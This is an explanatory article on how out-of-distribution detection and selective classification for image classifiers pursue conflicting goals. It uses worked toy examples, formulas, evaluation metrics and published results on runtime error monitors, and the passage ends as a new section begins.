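# Out-of-distribution detection and selective classification: why their objectives can conflict in reliable prediction

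## What do out-of-distribution detection and selective classification each try to reject?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or one of several diagnoses for a scan. It normally answers every time, without indicating which answers are wrong. One remedy is to let the system decline some inputs and hand them to a person. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection declines inputs that come from a different source than the classifier's training data, while selective classification declines inputs the classifier will probably get wrong.

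Out-of-distribution detection rejects unfamiliar inputs, while selective classification rejects predictions that are likely to be wrong. Papers on both subjects tend to open with the same motivation. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue roughly that classifiers can fail silently when test data differ from training data, so medicine and driving need a way to catch likely errors. A small example shows how the two policies differ.

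Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs using ordinary daylight photographs, and it receives four new pictures. The first plainly shows a cat, and the classifier labels it a cat. The second comes from the same source as the training photographs, but the cat is curled up with its face hidden, and the classifier labels it a dog. The third shows a cat under red stage lighting, which never occurred in training, but the classifier still labels it a cat. The fourth shows an aeroplane, which the classifier labels a dog because it has only two labels.

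| Input | Source | Prediction | Goal of OOD detection | Goal of selective classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | Training distribution | Right | Accept | Accept |
| Hidden-face cat | Training distribution | Wrong | Accept | Reject |
| Red-lit cat | Another distribution, known class | Right | Reject, if "OOD" includes such changes | Accept |
| Aeroplane | Another distribution, unknown class | Wrong | Reject | Reject |

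OOD detection and selective classification agree on the clear cat and the aeroplane, but not on the other two cats. The hidden-face cat comes from the usual source but is misclassified, so an OOD detector should accept it and a selective classifier should reject it. OOD detection in the broad sense should reject the red-lit cat, while selective classification should accept it because the prediction is correct.

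Textbook selective classification doesn't cover inputs like the aeroplane, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting where every input has a correct label among those classes, and errors come from overfitting or from gaps in the training data. The table applies the goal of selective classification (few wrong answers among those given) to an input that the theory usually leaves out.

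### From logits to a threshold

A neural network with K classes computes K real numbers for each input x, the logits z₁(x) to z_K(x), one per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

The model predicts the class with the largest pₖ, and that value is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Suppose the model gives the cat with the hidden face logits of 1.0 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog". Softmax converts these to about 0.40 and 0.60, so the prediction is "dog" with an MSP of 0.60. The logits here differ by 0.4. If they differed by 4.6, the MSP would be 0.99.

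Softmax divides all of its probability among the listed classes and leaves none for "neither", so it may well label an aeroplane a dog with a probability of 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network's wrong predictions had an average MSP of 80%.

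It is therefore misleading to read MSP as the probability that a prediction is correct, but MSP can still serve as a confidence score. The system computes this score for each input, accepts the input if the score is at least a threshold τ, and rejects it otherwise. This only requires the score to rank inputs usefully. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defends MSP on this ground, since the objection that softmax outputs are not probabilities does not address their ranking. Other scores use the logits directly, as energy scores do, or measure how far an input is from the training data in the network's feature space.

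OOD detection and selective classification can both use any of these scores and the same thresholding step. They differ over which order is useful.

### The two objectives side by side

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, write both problems in a form that allows a direct comparison. Let f be the classifier, and let g(x) equal 1 when the system accepts input x and 0 when it rejects it. Write Pᵢₙ for the distribution behind the training data and Pₒᵤₜ for some other distribution. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from Pᵢₙ and an OOD input from Pₒᵤₜ. With a small change of notation, OOD detection is then the problem

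minimise Pₒᵤₜ(g(x) = 1), subject to Pᵢₙ(g(x) = 0) ≤ b

In words: let through as few OOD inputs as possible while rejecting no more than a share b of the ID inputs. Selective classification is the problem

minimise Pᵢₙ(f(x) ≠ y and g(x) = 1), subject to Pᵢₙ(g(x) = 0) ≤ b

where y is the correct label. In words: let through as few wrong predictions as possible, under the same limit on rejections.

The two problems have the same constraint but minimise different quantities. The OOD objective depends on Pₒᵤₜ but not on the classifier f, so changing f does not change the ideal OOD detector. Rejecting an ID input counts the same toward the constraint whether f classified it correctly or not. The selective objective depends on f but not on Pₒᵤₜ, so an OOD input such as an aeroplane has no effect on it.

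Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a selective classifier as the pair (f, g), and they measure it by two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system predicts, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over the distribution of inputs, and ℓ is the loss. For the ordinary error rate, ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If a system receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 24 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3%. Narasimhan and colleagues minimise the numerator of selective risk, so the two formulations agree at a fixed coverage.

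Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk but never increases coverage, and often reduces it, so an operator has to set a limit on one of them. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between setting a maximum selective risk and maximising coverage, and setting a minimum coverage and minimising the risk. A hospital would set a maximum risk if it can tolerate one missed diagnosis in a thousand, or a minimum coverage of 80% if its doctors can review only a fifth of the scans.

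Misclassification detection is the related task of separating right from wrong predictions on ID inputs. Failure detection does the same for all inputs, whatever caused the error, so the hidden-face cat and the aeroplane both count as failures and the red-lit cat does not.

### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An input can come from another distribution in two ways. Under covariate shift, it looks different from the training data but still belongs to one of the classifier's classes. The red-lit cat is an example, and Jaeger and colleagues list others: blurred or noisy images, scans from another hospital's machines, and breeds of a known animal that were missing from the training set. Under new-class shift, which many papers call semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. New-class inputs can be near the training data or far from it. For a classifier of apes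 and bears, a meerkat is near and a photograph of a house number is far.

A network can classify an OOD input correctly only under covariate shift, because under new-class shift every available label is wrong.

Correct predictions are common under covariate shift. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured a standard network's accuracy. It fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No step marks where the images stop being from "the same distribution". Guérin and colleagues ask whether images at factor 2 should count as OOD when the network still classifies four in five of them correctly, and they find no objective answer. New classes are easier to define as OOD because a label is either among the known classes or not.

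Partly for this reason, much of the literature reserves the term OOD for new classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that most work takes "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so OOD test data must share no class with the training data. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly adopts this definition, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduces OOD data as samples that belong to no training category. There is also a practical motive, because people generally expect a classifier to cope with new lighting or a new camera, and a separate field, domain generalisation, works on this problem. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) concludes that a detector should accept shifted images when the model can predict on them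 reliably.

The narrow reading has exceptions, for which the broad reading is sensible. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification and privacy-sensitive uses, where a designer may want predictions only on inputs that closely match the training distribution. They also mention game-playing systems that nobody intends to work outside their training environment.

If OOD means new classes only, the red-lit cat in the table at the start no longer counts as OOD. The conflict over it then disappears by definition, although no experiment has shown that detectors handle such inputs well. The hidden-face cat is not OOD under either reading of the term, so the conflict over it remains.

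### How researchers score a score

The standard measures evaluate a confidence score only by how well its ranking of the inputs separates two chosen groups. Suppose we add a clear picture of a dog to the four pictures, and MSP ranks the five as in the table below. Each step down the table lowers the threshold enough to accept one more input.

| Input admitted | MSP | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
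|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.99 | Right | 20% | 0/1 = 0% |
| Clear dog | 0.97 | Right | 40% | 0/2 = 0% |
| Aeroplane | 0.90 | Wrong | 60% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Red-lit cat | 0.80 | Right | 80% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Hidden-face cat | 0.60 | Wrong | 100% | 2/5 = 40% |

The last two columns form a risk-coverage curve. Risk doesn't always rise with coverage. Here it falls when the red-lit cat is admitted, because that prediction is right and the one before it was wrong. The area under this curve, AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. If we join the points with straight lines and set the risk to zero below 20% coverage, the AURC is 0.157. A score that ranked all three right predictions above both wrong ones would lower it to 0.09. No score could lower it to zero, because full coverage includes the classifier's two errors. AURC therefore depends on both the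 classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that it is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the "positive" group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the "negative" group. A perfect ordering gives 100%, and random scoring gives 50%. The result depends on which groups the researcher compares, and the two fields compare different ones.

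In selective classification and misclassification detection, the positive group consists of correct predictions and the negative group of wrong ones. The five pictures include three correct predictions and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in every pair except one, where the red-lit cat scores below the aeroplane, so the AUROC is 83%. OOD detection compares ID inputs with OOD inputs. If the red-lit cat counts as OOD, the ID input scores higher in only four of the six pairs, because the hidden-face cat scores below both OOD pictures, and the AUROC is 67%. If OOD means new classes only, the red-lit cat counts as ID. The aeroplane then scores below two of the ID pictures and above the other two, so the AUROC drops to 50%, no better than chance, even though the pictures' scores are the same in all three cases.

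Papers on OOD detection also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. The researcher sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, then measures the share of OOD inputs that also pass. An early example is *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), whose detector ODIN cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. Zhu and colleagues apply the same measure to right and wrong predictions, setting the threshold so that 95% of right predictions pass and measuring the share of wrong ones that also pass. The toy example has only three ID pictures, so the OOD version has to admit all three. This lowers the threshold to 0.60 and admits both OOD pictures, for an FPR95 of 100%. The right-or-wrong version can keep the threshold at 0.80, which admits the aeroplane but rejects the hidden-face cat, for an FPR95 of 50%.

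An AUROC or FPR95 means little unless the reader knows which groups it compares. AUROC also measures only how well a score separates those groups, not how many predictions fall into each. A classifier that makes many easily detected errors can therefore have a high AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, yet give more wrong answers overall than another classifier. This is one reason Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC for failure detection.

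### How the two fields began

The option to reject is the much older of the two ideas. Jaeger and colleagues trace it to work by Chow in 1957. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is too low. Early work on neural networks followed a cost model, in which the user assigns penalties to errors and rejections and the system picks the threshold that minimises the total. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener described the trade-off through the risk-coverage curve, which doesn't require these penalties.

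Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this approach to deep networks. They argued that meaningful penalties are often hard to set, for example for disengaging a car's autopilot, and let the user state a tolerable error rate instead. Their procedure takes a trained classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled examples. It sorts the examples by score and runs a binary search for a threshold. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and computes an upper bound on the true error rate, then moves the threshold depending on whether the bound is below the target. With a network that was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and a target of 1% error, the system answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand classes, they guaranteed 2% error with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the images,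 counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five.

The guarantee applies only when future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. When Jaeger and colleagues ran the procedure on corrupted images, using a different confidence score, the guarantees began to fail. The guarantee does not apply at all to a picture of an aeroplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier.

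Work under the name "OOD detection" is more recent. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term. They also introduced the setup, followed in later work, of training on one public dataset and using a different one as the OOD test set. Their proposed score, MSP, is the same quantity that Geifman and El-Yaniv later called "softmax response" and described as long-standing folklore among neural-network researchers. The two fields therefore entered the deep-learning period with the same baseline, less than a year apart.

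In a 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on error detection and OOD detection, which they called "two related problems", and reported separate results for each. The scores were close for the CIFAR-10 network, where MSP separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 93% and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with 95%. They were further apart for a program that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text, where MSP reached 96% for right against wrong but only 61% for telling newspaper text from weblogs, which are written in a similar style. Guérin and colleagues later noted that Hendrycks and Gimpel had presented the two problems together without asking whether detecting OOD inputs was a stand-in for detecting errors.

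Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to recognise speech sounds and then mixed background noise into the recordings. The network's error rate barely rose, from 29.69% on the clean test set to 30.43% on the noisy recordings. MSP therefore had little signal for telling the two apart, and its AUROC for airport noise was 75%. An additional module, trained to distinguish clean recordings from artificially noised ones, reached 100%. They counted this as a success because, they argued, it may be important to know that an input is OOD even when it does not greatly confuse the network. For selective classification, however, there was little reason to reject noisy recordings over clean ones, since the network was barely more likely to misclassify them.

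## Would a perfect out-of-distribution detector make predictions reliable?

A perfect OOD detector would remove the errors on unfamiliar inputs but none of the errors on familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's noisy speech recordings are an extreme case, because the network misclassified them barely more often than the clean ones. If half of all recordings were noisy, rejecting that half would lower the error rate only from 30.06% to 29.69%.

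Most changes to an input harm predictions more than that noise did, so a perfect detector usually helps more. The benefit depends on how often OOD inputs arrive and how often the classifier gets them wrong.

### The training domain and the model's scope

Guérin and colleagues study runtime monitors, components that check a network's predictions while a system is running and discard the unsafe ones. They compare two sets of inputs. The in-distribution domain, D_ID, contains every input that comes from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope, D_f, contains every input that the classifier f gets right:

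D_f = { x : f(x) is the correct label of x }

A perfect OOD detector accepts exactly the inputs in D_ID, while a perfect error monitor accepts exactly those in D_f. Guérin and colleagues call the monitor's task "out-of-model-scope detection", another name for failure detection. They describe OOD detection as a stand-in for this task, based on the belief that a network performs well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on all others.

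A perfect OOD detector can still accept wrong predictions and reject correct ones. An ID error, like the cat with the hidden face, lies inside D_ID but outside the model's scope, so the detector accepts it and the system becomes less safe. A correctly classified OOD input, like the red-lit cat, lies inside the scope but outside D_ID, so the detector rejects it. This reduces availability, the engineering term for a system's readiness to deliver correct service.

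If OOD means new classes only, a perfect detector discards no correct predictions, because the classifier cannot label a new-class input correctly. However, the detector still accepts every ID input that the classifier gets wrong.

Retraining or replacing the classifier changes the scope, D_f, and therefore the ideal error monitor. The ideal OOD detector stays the same because D_ID doesn't depend on the classifier.

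### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs. Of these, 9,000 are in-distribution, and it classifies 95% of them correctly. Another 400 belong to new classes, so it gets all of them wrong. The remaining 600 are covariate-shifted, and it gets 80% of them right.

| Group | Inputs | Right | Wrong | Perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9,000 | 8,550 | 450 | Accepts all |
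| New class | 400 | 0 | 400 | Rejects all |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 480 | 120 | Rejects all |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,030 | 970 | Rejects 1,000 |

Without a detector, the error rate is 970 in 10,000, or 9.7%. A perfect OOD detector (in the broad sense) accepts the 9,000 ID inputs, including 450 errors, so the error rate falls to 5.0%. It rejects the other 1,000 inputs, which include 520 of the 970 errors (54%) and 480 correct predictions, so almost half of its rejections are unnecessary.

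A perfect detector that flags only new classes would reject only 400 inputs and discard no correct predictions. It would catch 41% of the errors, leaving an error rate of 5.9% among accepted predictions.

A selective classifier that also rejects 1,000 inputs does better than the perfect OOD detector if it catches more than 520 errors. Its confidence score can be far from perfect and still achieve this, since a perfect score would catch all 970 errors.

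Suppose an engineer improves the classifier so that it gets 90% of the covariate-shifted inputs right and performs as before on the rest. The perfect OOD detector still rejects the same 1,000 inputs, but it discards 540 correct predictions instead of 480. The user doesn't benefit from the improvement, because it affects only inputs that the detector rejects.

### How many errors a perfect detector can catch

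The general result needs three numbers. Let p be the share of inputs that are OOD, r the classifier's error rate on those inputs, and e its error rate on ID inputs. OOD errors then make up a share pr of all inputs, and ID errors a share (1 − p)e. A perfect detector rejects every OOD input and no ID input, so it catches all the OOD errors and none of the ID errors:

share of errors caught = pr / (pr + (1 − p)e)

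share of rejections that were errors = pr / p = r

error rate among accepted predictions = e

In the example above, p is 0.10, r is 0.52 and e is 0.05. The share of errors caught is 0.052 / (0.052 + 0.045), or 54%, as before.

A perfect detector rejects every OOD input, so the error rate on the remaining predictions is e, whatever p and r are. This is lower than the error rate without rejection only when r is greater than e. If the OOD inputs are easier than the usual ones, for instance because they come from a camera that takes sharper pictures, rejecting them raises the error rate.

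The share of errors the detector catches falls quickly as OOD inputs become rarer. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD (p = 0.01), all of them from new classes (r = 1), and the classifier errs on 5% of ID inputs (e = 0.05). The detector then catches 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17% of the errors, and the error rate drops from 5.95% to 5.0%. The table gives the share of errors caught for other values, with r = 1 throughout, the most favourable case for OOD detection.

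| Share of inputs that are OOD | ID error rate 1% | ID error rate 5% | ID error rate 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 29% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 79% |

A perfect new-class detector catches nine in ten errors only if the classifier is already very accurate on ID inputs or new-class inputs are common. If the classifier's error rate on ID inputs is 5%, about 31% of all inputs must come from new classes. If only 1% do, the classifier must be about 99.9% accurate on ID inputs.

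### Guérin and colleagues' experiment

Guérin and colleagues checked whether common test sets show the same gaps. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as ID datasets, and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, such as house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Three contained covariate shift, produced by brightening, blurring or pixelating the test images. The last three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to make the network fail. With two network architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, this gave 54 test scenarios.

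Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector. They already knew which test images were ID, so they had the detector accept all of those and reject the rest. They measured how well its rejections matched the network's errors, using recall, the share of errors that the detector rejected, and precision, the share of its rejections that were errors.

For new classes, the median recall over 18 experiments was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for covariate shift and adversarial attacks. Precision was exactly 1 for new classes, because the network can't correctly label an image from a class it wasn't trained on. It was substantially lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks, where the network classified many of the rejected images correctly.

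The networks' classification errors account for much of the missing recall. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from an overlapping team, used the same three datasets and pre-trained networks from the same source. It reports test accuracies of 92 to 93% on CIFAR-10, 88 to 89% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-100. If a test contains equal numbers of ID and new-class images, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + e), which gives a recall of about 0.93 for the CIFAR-10 networks, 0.90 for SVHN and 0.79 for CIFAR-100.

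The median near 0.93 depends on a test set with a great many OOD images. If only 1% of inputs came from new classes, a perfect detector paired with the CIFAR-100 networks would catch about 4% of their errors.

### Comparing and fitting real monitors

The same experiment included six real monitors. Four use the logits: MSP, the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits), and a version of each with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations inside the network before it computes the logits. The other two use the network's features, the numbers in its last layer before classification. The Mahalanobis monitor measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class cluster. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects any input whose features fall outside them.

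Guérin and colleagues compared each pair of monitors over the 54 scenarios with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another across many paired results. They did this once for detecting OOD inputs and once for detecting the network's errors, and the monitors ranked differently. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD inputs. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see for errors. A developer who picked a monitor from its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

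The choice of target also affects how to build a monitor. Monitors usually learn what counts as normal from all the training data. This makes sense for OOD detection, since every training image is ID by definition, but it makes less sense to include images the network misclassifies when the goal is to catch errors. The ResNet in this study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and in a two-dimensional map of the features, those images tended to lie far from the others. A box that must contain them is much larger and lets more errors through.

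Guérin and colleagues therefore fitted a simple Outside-the-Box monitor with and without the misclassified training images. Leaving them out raised the monitor's mean recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places, although a Wilcoxon test showed a slight but consistent loss. The gain in recall is small next to the spread between scenarios (a standard deviation of about 0.18), and they tested only this monitor, but leaving out the images takes almost no extra effort.

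### Later tests

Guérin and colleagues released the work in 2022 and published it at AAAI in 2023. The images were small even for the time. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) warn that results on datasets of small images can differ substantially from results in larger settings. Using 13 networks trained on ImageNet, they tested how well nine scores separate ImageNet images from images of new classes, and how well the same scores separate right predictions from wrong ones in that mixture.

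The better score again depended on the task. Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as its score, was slightly better than MSP at finding new classes (AUROC 80.5% against 79.8%) but worse at finding errors (84.1% against 86.9%). The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. Max-Logit was worse at finding errors because it gave higher ranks to ImageNet images that the networks had misclassified, and a perfect OOD detector would also accept these errors.

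The best monitors on the small datasets were not the best here. ReAct had helped Guérin and colleagues find errors, but here its AUROC for finding errors was only 65.7%, far below that of MSP. But a monitor's rank on one target was again a poor guide to its rank on the other. FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, tests this on more kinds of shift.

Both comparisons leave open how an operator would set the threshold. Guérin and colleagues gave each score-based monitor the threshold with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires knowing the answers. Dang and colleagues tested what happens when the operator doesn't know which threat will arrive. They tuned thresholds for 24 monitors on ID images alone, on ID images plus the coming threat, on ID images plus eight other threats, and on all of these together. Thresholds worked best when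 the tuning data included the coming threat and no others. Thresholds tuned on ID images plus a mixture of unrelated threats did no better than well-tuned thresholds from ID images alone.

They also found that tuning for F1 led the monitor to reject every image in the evaluation set in 116 of 864 early runs. Published comparisons of monitors, on either target, therefore tend to show how well a monitor performs once someone has found a good threshold, and a deployed system may do worse.

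### Where does the training distribution end?

So far the argument has assumed that a perfect OOD detector is at least well defined. For covariate shift, it isn't, because someone has to decide how much change makes an input OOD. The brightened CIFAR-10 images show how much depends on that decision. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images at each of the four brightness levels. At the accuracies that Guérin and colleagues measured, the network gets 937, 804, 552 and 379 of them right, and it makes 1,328 errors in total. Three people who draw the line in different places would each have a different "perfect" detector:

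| Brightness factors counted as OOD | Errors caught | Correct predictions discarded | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1,265 (95%) | 1,735 | 6.3% |
| 3 and 4 | 1,069 (80%) | 931 | 13.0% |
| 4 only | 621 (47%) | 379 | 23.6% |

Each of the three detectors would have an AUROC of 100% against its own OOD labels. Which one is preferable depends on how many errors and how many lost good predictions the operator can tolerate, not on what "distribution" means.

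In practice, researchers avoid the problem by treating the test images that accompany a training set as ID. Guérin and colleagues cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that makes even this choice look arbitrary. In spaces with as many dimensions as images have, new images almost never lie between the training images, so a network has to extrapolate to ordinary test data too. Only the training images are therefore unambiguously ID. Human annotators can't reliably decide which other images should count as ID either, because the images people find strange aren't necessarily the ones that are difficult for a network.

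Guérin and colleagues offer one clear definition, which counts a set of images as OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a limit that the user chooses. This makes "OOD" depend on the classifier. A user can apply the definition to detect that a camera has degraded over the past week, but not to decide whether to reject a single image, because accuracy is a property of a set.

It can also be unclear whether a class is new. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found several such cases when they assembled new-class images for ImageNet classifiers. An earlier dataset had counted "pastry dough" as new although "dough" is an ImageNet class. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless they see the two side by side. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned animals and vehicles, so a cat could count as either a new class or an unusual animal. The researchers spent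 20 hours choosing 637 clearly distinct classes and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) makes this complaint more generally, noting that classes can differ at many levels of detail and that researchers haven't agreed on which differences make an image OOD. Which differences count also affects the result above. If a photograph of a viola counts as a new class, the label "violin" is an error and r stays at 1. If the operator accepts "violin" for both instruments, r falls below 1, and a perfect new-class detector discards useful predictions.

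### Making the label depend on the model

One solution is to reject the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) label each test input z = +1 if the deployed classifier gets it right and z = −1 if it gets it wrong, and the detector's task is to predict z. The detector should then reject misclassified ID inputs and all new-class inputs, and accept correctly classified inputs regardless of their distribution.

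This settles a disagreement over covariate shift. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) notes that a handful of studies count all covariate-shifted inputs as ID, while others count them all as OOD. Averly and Chao treat both conventions as special cases of their own convention. Accepting all the shifted inputs, as the ID convention does, is right if the classifier labels them all correctly, and rejecting them all is right if it labels them all incorrectly. Both conventions also assume that the classifier makes no ID errors.

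Real classifiers fall in between and vary widely. Averly and Chao measured accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet: newly collected photographs (V2), sketches, images in other artistic styles (R), and photographs chosen because classifiers had misclassified them with high confidence (A). They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions of CLIP, a network trained on much more varied data.

| Classifier | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
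|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 59.5% | 35.5% | 60.6% | 22.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 version | 75.8% | 59.6% | 87.7% | 70.7% |

A perfect OOD detector would reject all of these images for all three classifiers. For every 1,000 ImageNet-R images, it would discard 362 correct predictions by the ordinary network and 877 by the strongest CLIP model.

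OOD detection scores can make a better classifier look worse. Averly and Chao set a threshold on MSP that admitted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, then counted how many ImageNet-R images also passed. With the ordinary ResNet-50, 71.6% passed, and with the strongest CLIP model, 96.1% did. Judged as OOD detection, performance fell from poor to almost useless. But CLIP could classify most of the extra images that passed, so much of the apparent decline comes from the classifier's improvement.

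CLIP also makes "training distribution" harder to apply. Averly and Chao used it without further training on ImageNet, so calling ImageNet "in-distribution" for it is a convention. Whether CLIP's prediction is correct remains well defined, which is a practical advantage of their label.

Researchers can compute the label z because they have the correct answers, but a running system doesn't have them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a criterion that a system could check as it runs. The criterion counts an input as outside the model's scope if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its prediction has been shown to rely. Like z, this criterion depends on the model, but a network could have the right features and still give a wrong answer. The criterion's usefulness therefore depends on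 how often missing features and errors coincide.

The terms are clearer if "OOD" refers only to the source of an input and "failure detection" refers to predicting z. Otherwise, a misclassified photograph from the training set would count as out-of-distribution.

### The case for a label that ignores the model

Some researchers want OOD detection to stay independent of the classifier. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) separates the decision to reject from the prediction. It argues that an input from outside the source distribution should be rejected because the output "may not be reliable", which is a weaker claim than saying the output is wrong.

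This weaker claim matters because a developer normally measures a classifier's accuracy on ID data, which is little guide to its accuracy on other inputs. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the developer would have measured an error rate of 5%, while users would have experienced 9.7%, a figure that would have changed with the number or kind of OOD inputs. With a perfect detector, users would have experienced the 5.0% that the developer expected. The error rate would be predictable in this way even if it were high.

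Predictability also matters for selective classification, because the guarantees of Geifman and El-Yaniv require future inputs to come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. A perfect OOD detector would remove the inputs that most obviously break this condition, and a selective classifier could then reduce the remaining 5.0%. But the accepted inputs would still have to arrive in the usual proportions. A long run of cats with hidden faces would raise the error rate even though it lies entirely within D_ID.

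*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further and recommends that detectors estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. It objects to using a classifier's predictions for this because engineers design networks so that predictions stay the same when the lighting or the position of an object changes. The better they succeed, the less the predictions can reveal about such a change. This argument about how to detect shift is sound, but it doesn't make shift a better indicator of error. The formula for errors caught applies equally to a detector built this way.

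Some applications need to identify out-of-distribution inputs, not just wrong predictions. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point to systems that collect examples of new classes in order to learn them later. Such a system has to find, for example, photographs of unknown animals, and misclassified photographs of known animals don't help it learn a new class.

Another argument concerns what happens when the classifier's internal signals break down. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, tested two monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their OOD monitor used only the image, and rejected it if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme. Their failure monitor used Outside-the-Box on the network's logits, fitted only to correct detections.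 They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place.

The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Each monitor caught about a fifth of these errors, but the OOD monitor also rejected correct predictions on 15.0% of all images, more than twice the failure monitor's 6.6%. Only 21% of the OOD monitor's rejections were errors, compared with 38% for the failure monitor and an expected 20.2% if images were rejected at random.

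The result reversed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With medium Gaussian noise, the network failed on 60% of them. The OOD monitor rejected every image, so it caught all the errors but also discarded the 40% that the network got right. The failure monitor caught only 6% of the errors, and just 20% of its rejections were errors, compared with the 60% expected from random rejection. Dario and colleagues attribute the failure monitor's poor performance to its dependence on the network, since noise that disrupts the network's features also disrupts a monitor that uses them.

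They therefore recommend an OOD monitor before the network and a failure monitor after it. They also tested a third monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the system's design limits. On the ordinary images, the three together caught about half of the errors and discarded good predictions on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

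## Why does a score that is good at one task often do worse at the other?

ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, such as the hidden-face cat, should score high for OOD detection but low for failure detection. Raising or lowering their scores can therefore improve performance on one task while harming it on the other.

### Three groups of inputs

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study a classifier that receives a mixture of ID and new-class inputs. They sort the inputs into three groups: correctly classified ID, misclassified ID and OOD. OOD detection separates both ID groups from the OOD inputs, whereas failure detection separates the correctly classified ID inputs from the other two groups, because rejecting an ID input does no harm if the classifier would have got it wrong.

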